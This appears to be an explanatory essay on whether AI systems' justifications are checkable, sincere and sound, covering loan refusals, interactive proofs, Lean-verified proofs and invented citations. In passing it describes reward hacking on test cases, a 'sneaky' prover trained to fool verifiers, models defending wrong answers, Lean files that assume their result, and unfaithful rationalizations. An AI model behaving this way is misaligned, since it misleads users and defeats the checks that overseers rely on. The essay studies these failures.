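# Getting AI systems to justify their outputs with reasons that are checkable, sincere and sound

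## What a justification is and what is asked of one

A justification is a statement offered to show that an output is correct or an action is right. AI systems now often produce such statements. For example, a chatbot that suggests a drug dose explains why the dose suits the patient, and a lender's software gives a reason for each refusal. People who rely on these outputs need reasons that they can check, that actually led the system to its output, and that are good. Researchers have developed methods for each of these needs, from formal proofs to training in honest self-report, but a method that meets one need may not meet the others.

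### Language models and their training

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how texts continue, and answer a question by continuing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, describes how developers make them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers shape it for use, often by reinforcement learning. A judge scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge may be a person who picks the better of two answers, or a second model that imitates such people. For mathematics and code, it may be a program that tests whether the answer is correct.

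Training responds only to the score. If the score contains errors, training reinforces any behaviour that exploits them, and the model learns to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might learn to write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. The same can happen with justifications, because a judge who cannot tell a correct argument from one that only sounds correct will give both the same score.

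A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Developers produce a reasoning model by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write a long chain of thought first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with a model that writes no chain of thought, using responses adapted from real ones. Both were given a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a chain of thought wrongly answered "sugar cube" and then gave a reason for every line of the riddle, saying that a white cube looks dark in coffee, that people keep sugar on a high shelf, and that the cube stays dry until somebody drops it in the cup. The reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and chose the coffee bean, but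 its chain of thought is also a weak argument. In one sentence, it notes that height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use pencils and candles, and presents this as a point in favour of those answers when it is plainly a point against them.

The defence of the sugar cube is plausible, meaning it could convince a reader, but it came after the answer and so cannot have produced it.

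### Justification, explanation and rationalization

An explanation states what caused an output, whether or not the cause was a good reason. A rationalization is a justification built to support an output that the system reached on other grounds. The builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a specialist field, encountered the difference between justification and explanation more than four decades ago.

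Their example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT that recommended doses of a heart drug whose helpful and poisonous doses lie close together. The program could turn its own code into English. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reproduces what a doctor would have read about calcium: if the patient's serum calcium is above 10, or the patient receives calcium intravenously, the program sets a reduction factor to 0.75 and adds high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. So the program had a list of reasons, and high calcium was on it. What the doctor could not learn from the printout is why high calcium is a reason. (Calcium and digitalis both make it likelier that other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be fatal.)

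In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and taped their questions. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which a description of the code would have answered. Others asked questions like "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?", and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The trials were informal and the results were not formally analyzed, but they show that some users wanted medical reasons the program didn't give.

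Swartout (1983) wrote in *XPLAIN* that a justification tells why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. Existing programs could not give one because they could run without those principles, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers knew the principles but had not included them in the programs. Swartout therefore had a second program, an automatic programmer, write the code for a medical advice program. It started from abstract goals, combined stored medical facts and treatment methods into working code, and recorded every step. When a doctor asked why, the system, called XPLAIN, built its answer from that record. Swartout used it to rebuild major portions of the advice program.

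XPLAIN drew its justifications from the same record that showed how the program had been created, so the reason it gave for a piece of code was unlikely to differ from the reason the code was there. Swartout contrasted this with "canned text", sentences that programmers wrote in advance and attached to parts of the code. If somebody changed the code but not the sentence, the sentence might no longer describe what the program did. Language models are closer to canned text in this respect, because training adjusts weights without recording any principle behind the adjustment, and the model's explanation of its answer is itself generated text.

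A correct description of how an agent was trained does not justify what it did. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note the complaint that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". That may well explain what the agent did, but it would also be true of a harmful action that scored well, so it is no reason to think the action was right.

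People rationalize their decisions too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recalls the neuropsychology of confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions explain their actions coherently and confidently, but falsely. The patients believe their explanations, so they are not lying. Healthy people also do this. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that subjects gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, but that these reasons did not match how they had decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that people will even give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly switched, as part of its argument that a model's plausible rationale does not identify the source of a decision.

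Asking a language model for reasons can also change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on affordable housing in which language models stood in for members of the public. When a model was asked for its rationale before its answer, between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices under study changed, and the direction of the change depended on the model. A rationale therefore cannot be assumed to explain a choice the model would have made anyway. The experiment does not show which set of choices was better, or whether the rationales were accurate for the choices that followed them.

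### Good reasons and operative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish two meanings of "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. An operative reason is a consideration that led someone, or some system, to act or answer as it did. (The usual term is "motivating reason", but "operative" leaves open whether a machine has motives.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, and that is her operative reason. If she then cites child obesity in her speech, she gives a good reason for the tax, but not the one she acted on.

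Operative reasons can also be false. Othello's operative reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, but she has been faithful, so his false belief explains the killing. Software can also act on a false reason. If a clerk types an extra zero in an applicant's debt and a lending system refuses the loan as a result, the operative reason is a large debt that does not exist. The typing error explains the refusal, and there may be no normative reason for it.

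All this assumes that the output came from some consideration a person could understand, which is not guaranteed. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, ten layers of 128 units each, and lets her watch some 100,000 input numbers pass through it. She points to the figure 13,483 in the middle and asks what it means about her creditworthiness, and the bank replies that it means nothing in particular by itself. The bank cannot say whether her score came from her income, her late card payments or the French film fans she follows on Twitter.

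### Three answers to a refused applicant

A simpler bank example makes the three requirements easier to see. The bank's system refuses a woman a loan, and she asks why. She could get one of four answers, the last of which sounds reasonable but has no other merit. For the answer that cites a confidential score, we assume that the score really did decide the refusal and that it predicts default well. For the other three, we assume that the system refused her because of her postcode.

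| What the bank tells her | Can she check it? | Did it drive the refusal? | Is it a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A confidential score shows high risk" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Your debt is 52% of your income and our limit is 45%" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You live in this postcode" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "People who spend as you do usually default within two years" (which is untrue) | No | No | No |

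The confidential score is not checkable. A justification is checkable if its recipient can test whether it is correct with the time, knowledge and tools she has, so an auditor may be able to check a justification that the applicant cannot. Lucie's case shows that disclosure alone is not enough, since she could see every number and still could not check the justification.

The debt ratio passes that test. The applicant can work out the 52% from her payslips and loan statements, and she can look up the limit if the bank publishes it. Both figures are correct, and a debt above the limit is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. But the bank refused hers for a different reason, which she cannot discover by checking the figures. She would need other evidence, such as the bank's decisions on people with the same debt and a different address.

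The bank's answer can be insincere or unfaithful. A statement is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes, including about the speaker's own reasons. Stated reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. If the part of the system that writes the letter has the information that the postcode decided the case but cites the debt instead, the letter is insincere. If that part receives only the file and the verdict and infers that the debt was the reason, the letter may be sincere, as a confabulating patient's explanation may be, but it is still unfaithful.

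LIME, a program discussed in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), works rather like this. It explains a complex model's decisions by building a simple linear model that agrees with it around a single case. Steve, whom the complex model refused a loan, might be told that he would have got one with a higher income. But the simple model built for Stacey, another applicant, would have different weights, because each simple model matches the complex one only around its own case. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalization.

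They also argue that this matters less than people suppose. In their view, a justification needs only normative reasons, and a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without a full account of how it works, and an appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without looking for the true motives. The argument is strong for a single decision: if the applicant's debt really is over the limit, she has no claim to the loan, whatever happened inside the system. It is much weaker once she acts on what she was told. She pays her debt down to 44% of her income, applies again, and the system refuses her again. A supervisor who reads a thousand such letters will not find the word "postcode" in any of them. Babic and colleagues might still catch the bank, because they ask for an acceptable ethical justification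 of how benefits and harms fall across everyone affected, and a postcode rule ought to show up there. But the evidence against the bank would then come from the pattern of outcomes, not from the stated reasons.

The answer that names the postcode is honest and easy to confirm, but it is not normatively sound. A justification is normatively sound if its stated reasons are true and support the output by the standards that apply to it, and the example assumes a standard that judges applicants on their own finances, not their neighbours'. Postcodes may predict default, but whether that is enough depends on the standard. Being open about a bad reason does not make it a good one. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car, and anyone who came to understand that system would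 trust it less.

Each of the three serious answers fails a different requirement and meets the other two, so meeting any two requirements does not guarantee meeting the third. The answer about spending habits fails all three, but if an applicant received only one of the four letters, that one might well be the most persuasive.

Older lists of what goes wrong with automated decisions cover only part of this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for an American defence research programme, reports four problems that the computer scientist Ed Felten identified: confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice. The applicant and Lucie run into the first two when they try to check a score, and the last two fit the postcode. The letter about the debt ratio has no obvious place on the list, since nothing in it is secret, hard to follow or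 unfair on its face. That omission made more sense when the main difficulty was getting any account out of the machine than it does now that systems write fluent accounts on request.

### Arguments that users could not have produced

The applicant can check her justification fairly easily by comparing 52 with 45. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Most people who use such systems could not have found those solutions, and many could not follow them. Still, someone with enough training, or a suitable program, can verify a mathematical solution step by step. A treatment plan or an economic forecast may come with an argument that is just as hard for its reader to follow, and there may be no comparable procedure for testing it.

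People usually test a reason by comparing it with what they would have said themselves. In the sugar cube example, the high shelf seems a weak reason once the reader thinks of the coffee bean. A reader who can't think of the better answer can only judge the defence of the worse one, and language models write such defences well. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites work in computational social science in which evaluators sometimes judged model-written explanations stronger than those of paid crowdworkers. The people whose scores train the models have the same limit. Once arguments go beyond what these people could have produced or can test, their scores increasingly measure how convincing an argument is, and training then makes the models' arguments more convincing.

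## Justifications that a weaker party can verify

People can often confirm an answer that they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a good deal of trial and error by hand, but if a machine gives someone 83 and 97, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication. She doesn't have to trust the machine or know how it found the numbers. If AI systems could put their other arguments in a form like this, it would matter much less that readers could not have produced them.

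### Two error rates

The general theory goes back to 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced interactive proofs (*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, 2025). In an interactive proof, a prover supplies an argument and a weaker party, the verifier, checks it. In the standard version, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier can run only computations whose running time grows modestly (as a polynomial) with the length of the question. The verifier can also toss coins, so the prover cannot predict what it will ask. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

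Such a procedure can go wrong by rejecting something true or by accepting something false. It has completeness if it usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover. It has proof soundness if it rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a falsehood and a verifier that accepts everything never turns away a truth. (Proof soundness belongs to the checking procedure. Normative soundness, from the loan example, belongs to the stated reasons.)

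The theory is attractive for AI because proof soundness has to hold whatever the prover does, even if the prover has learned to sound convincing, knows the procedure and is trying to beat it.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds found a fast way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose an AI system instead gives the product as a matrix C with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), where the 13 is wrong.

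The verifier tosses a coin for each column and writes down a list t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C really is the product of A and B, the two sides always agree. With the wrong C there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Coin tosses t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
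| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fails |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. If every coin toss is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, that last toss decides whether the entry's error counts towards its row's total. The total comes out right for at most one of the two results, so the check catches the error with probability at least 1/2. Five checks with fresh tosses therefore leave a wrong product at most a 1/32 chance of passing, about 3%. The prover has to commit to C before the tosses, because otherwise it could choose its errors to fit them.

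For a grid this small, multiplying A by B is quicker than running the checks. But for two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five checks take about 30 million.

Random checking works much less well on other claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, because a speaker's panel begins before her keynote ends. An organizer who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the conflict. She would need 59 independent random checks to bring her chance of missing it below 5%, but only 20 checks to go through the whole list.

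The difference is that one wrong number in C makes half of all possible checks fail, whereas a double-booked speaker makes only one fail. A prover can sometimes make errors easier to catch by putting its argument in another form. Much of the theory encodes computations as polynomials, because two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points. If a prover passes off one as the other, comparing them at a random point out of a thousand exposes the switch at least 99% of the time. Arguments in ordinary prose are usually more like the schedule, because a false step on page nine doesn't show on any other page.

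### A verifier who makes mistakes

The classical verifier is assumed to carry out every check perfectly. This assumption suits a computer program, and recent work aimed at AI safety often keeps it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols with a single prover, whereas debate has two competing provers. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input, and the chance of accepting a false claim can be made arbitrarily small. A person is consulted only when the computation calls for a human judgment, which the protocol treats as correct by definition.

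Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier and assume she can make mistakes. She reviews one fixed claim over a limited number of rounds. In each round, she asks for a detail, the language model supplies it, and she checks it. She rejects the claim if a check fails, but also if she runs out of rounds, so a rejection does not show that the claim is false. She may also ask questions just to understand the answer, but these use up rounds and give her no evidence about the claim.

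The reviewer keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the claim passes a check. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, which is 1/2 for Freivalds' test, and the reviewer performs the check correctly with probability at least c. On the pessimistic assumption that a botched check always passes, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)). She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she tolerates of accepting a false claim.

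A reviewer who carries out Freivalds' test correctly 98% of the time and tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a false claim needs five passes before she accepts. A false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.51, so it passes four in a row with probability at most 6.8% and five in a row with probability at most 3.5%.

The first theorem establishes proof soundness, which means that if the claim is false, the reviewer accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows. The proof treats the evidence like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets all of it every round, at odds that are fair at best. On average his money cannot grow, so his chance of ever holding 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. The theorem holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds, as long as the bounds on q and c still hold after every possible exchange.

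The second theorem concerns completeness. If the claim is true, the reviewer accepts it with at least the probability that nothing goes wrong in any round. That probability is the product, over all the rounds she needs, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that she checks correctly. This guarantee, unlike the first, depends on an honest model.

More checks can therefore hurt. If the model always answers adequately, our reviewer accepts a true claim about 90% of the time after five checks (0.98⁵). With ten checks, the risk of accepting a false claim falls from about 3.5% to about 0.1%, but she accepts a true one only 82% of the time. If she also wants to reject no more than a tenth of true claims, five is the only number of checks guaranteed to meet both targets. Adding checks is likely to work less well in practice, because a person who spreads the same hour over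 more checks gives each less attention.

Several small checks can still be more reliable than a single thorough one. Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks on 20-by-20 matrices with multiplying the matrices out. Multiplying out is exact when done correctly, but they assume that the reviewer succeeds only 93.8% of the time. That leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a false product, which is above the 5% target that the five small checks meet. The result depends on this assumption, because multiplying out would also meet the target if it were only half as demanding as they suppose.

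The value of c is the hardest to establish. It has to hold even when the model's answers are accurate but presented in a way that makes the reviewer likely to make a mistake. An average success rate from a study of human checkers would not prove that it does. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do these checks reliably.

In the paper's simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier, and no humans took part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows the share of the first model's initial answers that the second model accepted unchanged.

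| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
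| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right, but on the harder exam Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which reports these runs, attributes the failure on the exam to the verifier lacking the knowledge to check the answers. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198 in one version of the test and 18 of 198 in another. None of these results test the theorems, because the verifying model chose its own questions and followed no threshold rule, which leaves its chance of exposing an error unknown.

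### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, is a far more dependable verifier of mathematics than a person or a language model. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. Its kernel, a small piece of code, confirms that every step follows from the axioms and what came before. Lean has had bugs, including one in the kernel that affected the soundness of its proof checking, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

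The same article gives an example of a proof too long for any human to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. He published the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the organisation that develops Lean said that it had run the code through the checker and had full confidence in the proof.

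Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem as stated in the code. Someone still has to check that this is the theorem people care about. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard result, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (Roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed stretch of the line has a highest point.) In a correct Lean version, there is one point that is at least as high as all the others. If the translator swaps two phrases, the statement becomes that for each point there is some point at least as high. That is true of any function, because each point is as high as itself, so Lean would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with maxima. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept the swapped version as readily as the right one.

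Translation can also hide an error in the original argument. The system in *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts who compared the translations with the students' work judged them unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). The most common cause was a small slip by the student, such as leaving out a transpose, that made the matrix dimensions incompatible. Lean could not process the faulty step, and the translating model repaired it, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

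Careful reading can show whether a formal statement matches its source. Human experts did this for *M2F* (2026), a project that translates whole textbooks. They compared each formal statement used as a test with its source and found none that needed changing. The project used model reviewers only to sort cases, because a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the translating one. Comparing statements takes expertise, but it is much less work than reading the proofs.

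### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more.

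OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

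Proof assistants catch sign errors, so it is unsurprising that this one turned up in a paper without Lean code. But three withdrawals are too few to show how much more reliable the formalized papers are, and the results that OpenAI had managed to formalize by October may have been the easier ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the papers that nobody has verified in Lean, which make up more than half of the total. Readers of those papers have only the prose to check, and one mathematician said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

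Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked, either. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems come with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that this theorem was the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it was.

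Xena advises that AI-written Lean code carries a strong signal once somebody has tested it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release. The caution is justified because whoever writes a Lean file can, for example, add new axioms, and a file that assumes the result it is meant to prove will pass the checker. A model that learned to satisfy the checker by any available means might well do something like this.

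A paper can also fail to match its Lean code when the code proves the right theorem. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

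In a later announcement, OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence proof in the released Lean code unless the author also proves certain properties of the theory. If the post is right, the advertised claim would lack a proof even if every line of the code were valid.

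The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more general doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This fairly describes what Lean gives its users, which is good grounds for belief without understanding. But Lean is an unusually open authority, because anyone with a computer can rerun the check, with a different kernel if they like. Readers can't do the same with an anonymous referee's verdict.

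### Training models to write checkable answers

Most questions cannot be expressed in Lean, and most users couldn't read the result anyway. Another approach is to train a model to make its ordinary arguments easier to check. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which a prover network learns to persuade a verifier network, which learns when to accept the prover's claims. They studied when the game's equilibria, where neither network gains by changing its strategy, amount to valid proof systems.

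Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned the idea into a training method for language models and tried it on school mathematics. They did so because ordinary training, which rewarded a model only for correct answers, made its written solutions harder to follow. In each round of their method, they first train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. Then they train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it also accepts. The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training in the next round, so that it learns to reject them.

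During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then gave solutions to people who had limited time and had not taken part in the training. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, which suggests that what is easy for a small model to check is often easy for a person too. They also judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The same procedure could train a model to be clear or to deceive people, depending only on what the researchers rewarded.

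This kind of training gives no guarantee like that of Freivalds' test, because the verifier is a network trained only against the tricks the sneaky prover happened to find. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) developed the theory further in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, again with verifiers that learn. They contrast their approach with Self-Proving Models, a method from Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that uses a fixed, hand-written verifier.

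A self-proving model answers a question and then has to prove to the fixed verifier that the answer is right. For example, the model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, and give the equation 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 as proof. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. These checks are enough because any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. If the model had answered 6, it could not have found a matching equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12.

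Proof soundness here holds for every prover and every question, regardless of how the model was trained. Training affects only completeness, which is how often the model proves a correct answer, averaged over the questions people are likely to ask. A badly trained model will therefore fail to convince the verifier rather than get a wrong answer accepted. However, somebody must first write a verifier for the kind of question at hand. This is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to do it for a treatment plan.

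### A proof and the route to it

Zhang and colleagues describe their aim as "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the reviewer decides whether to accept a claim without seeing how the model arrived at it. All the methods in this section work this way. The correctness of a factorization, for example, does not depend on whether the machine searched for it, remembered it or guessed.

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, reports that a model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean certificate for each only afterwards. These machine-checked certificates therefore don't record how the model reached its results. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results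 on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. These accounts may well be accurate, but Lean cannot check them.

This matters little to a mathematician who wants to use a theorem. It would matter more to the refused loan applicant, because she could not have learned anything about the role of her postcode in the decision from a flawless proof that 52 is more than 45.

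## Citations and other claims of evidence

Few answers can come with a proof, so a chatbot usually cites a source when it tells someone that a drug is safe in pregnancy or that a minister has resigned. The reader then has to decide whether the source justifies the claim.

### Four questions about a citation

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, supports the claim and is reliable, and whether the system relied on it or attached it afterwards. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that journalists found in chatbots' answers about the news, shows how a citation can pass some of these tests and fail others. When a journalist asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye is in the EU, it linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items"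 and cited a real White House page, but the page described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking. Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined since then and the total was 32.

None of these examples shows whether the chatbot got its answer from the source it cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, doesn't address this either. It covers only whether a source exists, supports the specific claim, and is adequate for the user's purpose. Those criteria are enough for a user who wants a good reason she can check. To learn the system's actual reason, she also needs to know whether the source helped produce the answer, because if it didn't, the citation is unfaithful.

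### Measuring support

An answer may contain a dozen claims, of which only some have support. Evaluators therefore split it into atomic claims, which are statements that each assert a single fact, and check them one by one. They then calculate two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about NATO with four claims and three citations:

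| Claim | Source cited | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO has 32 members | NATO's list of members | Yes |
| Sweden joined in 2024 | News report on Sweden's accession | Yes |
| Finland joined in 2023 | None | No source |
| NATO's headquarters are in Brussels | Article about a NATO summit in Brussels | No, it doesn't mention the headquarters |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Citations support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. All four claims are true, but if the chatbot had written "30 members" and cited the old CBC article, as Copilot did, the answer would be wrong and both scores would be unchanged.

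A system can raise its precision without helping the reader. If the chatbot deletes the summit article, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to say how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to the answer, "three months".

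The scores also depend on what the evaluator counts as support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, measures precision by having a model judge whether some key points of the statement come from the cited passage. The summit article mentions both NATO and Brussels, so it might well pass, and precision would be 100% again. So two audits that both report "citation precision" may have measured quite different things.

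### Audits of invented sources

Invented sources are easiest to count in scientific papers, because large databases list most of what a paper might cite. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase in the failure rate from its level before language models became common. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, an archive of physics, mathematics and computing preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The researchers estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across the four archives they studied, assuming the trend up to August continued.

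Most papers with invented references contain only a few, and reviewers often miss them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references until they were published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025 after three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Some of these references may come from paper mills, which produce fake research for sale, so the audit does not prove that language models wrote them all.

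Authors presumably remove some invented references before they publish, so the rate is likely to be higher in what AI systems write. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems that newer ones have since replaced. It counted a link as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. A broken link to a real page that was never archived would therefore also count. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were hallucinated by this measure.

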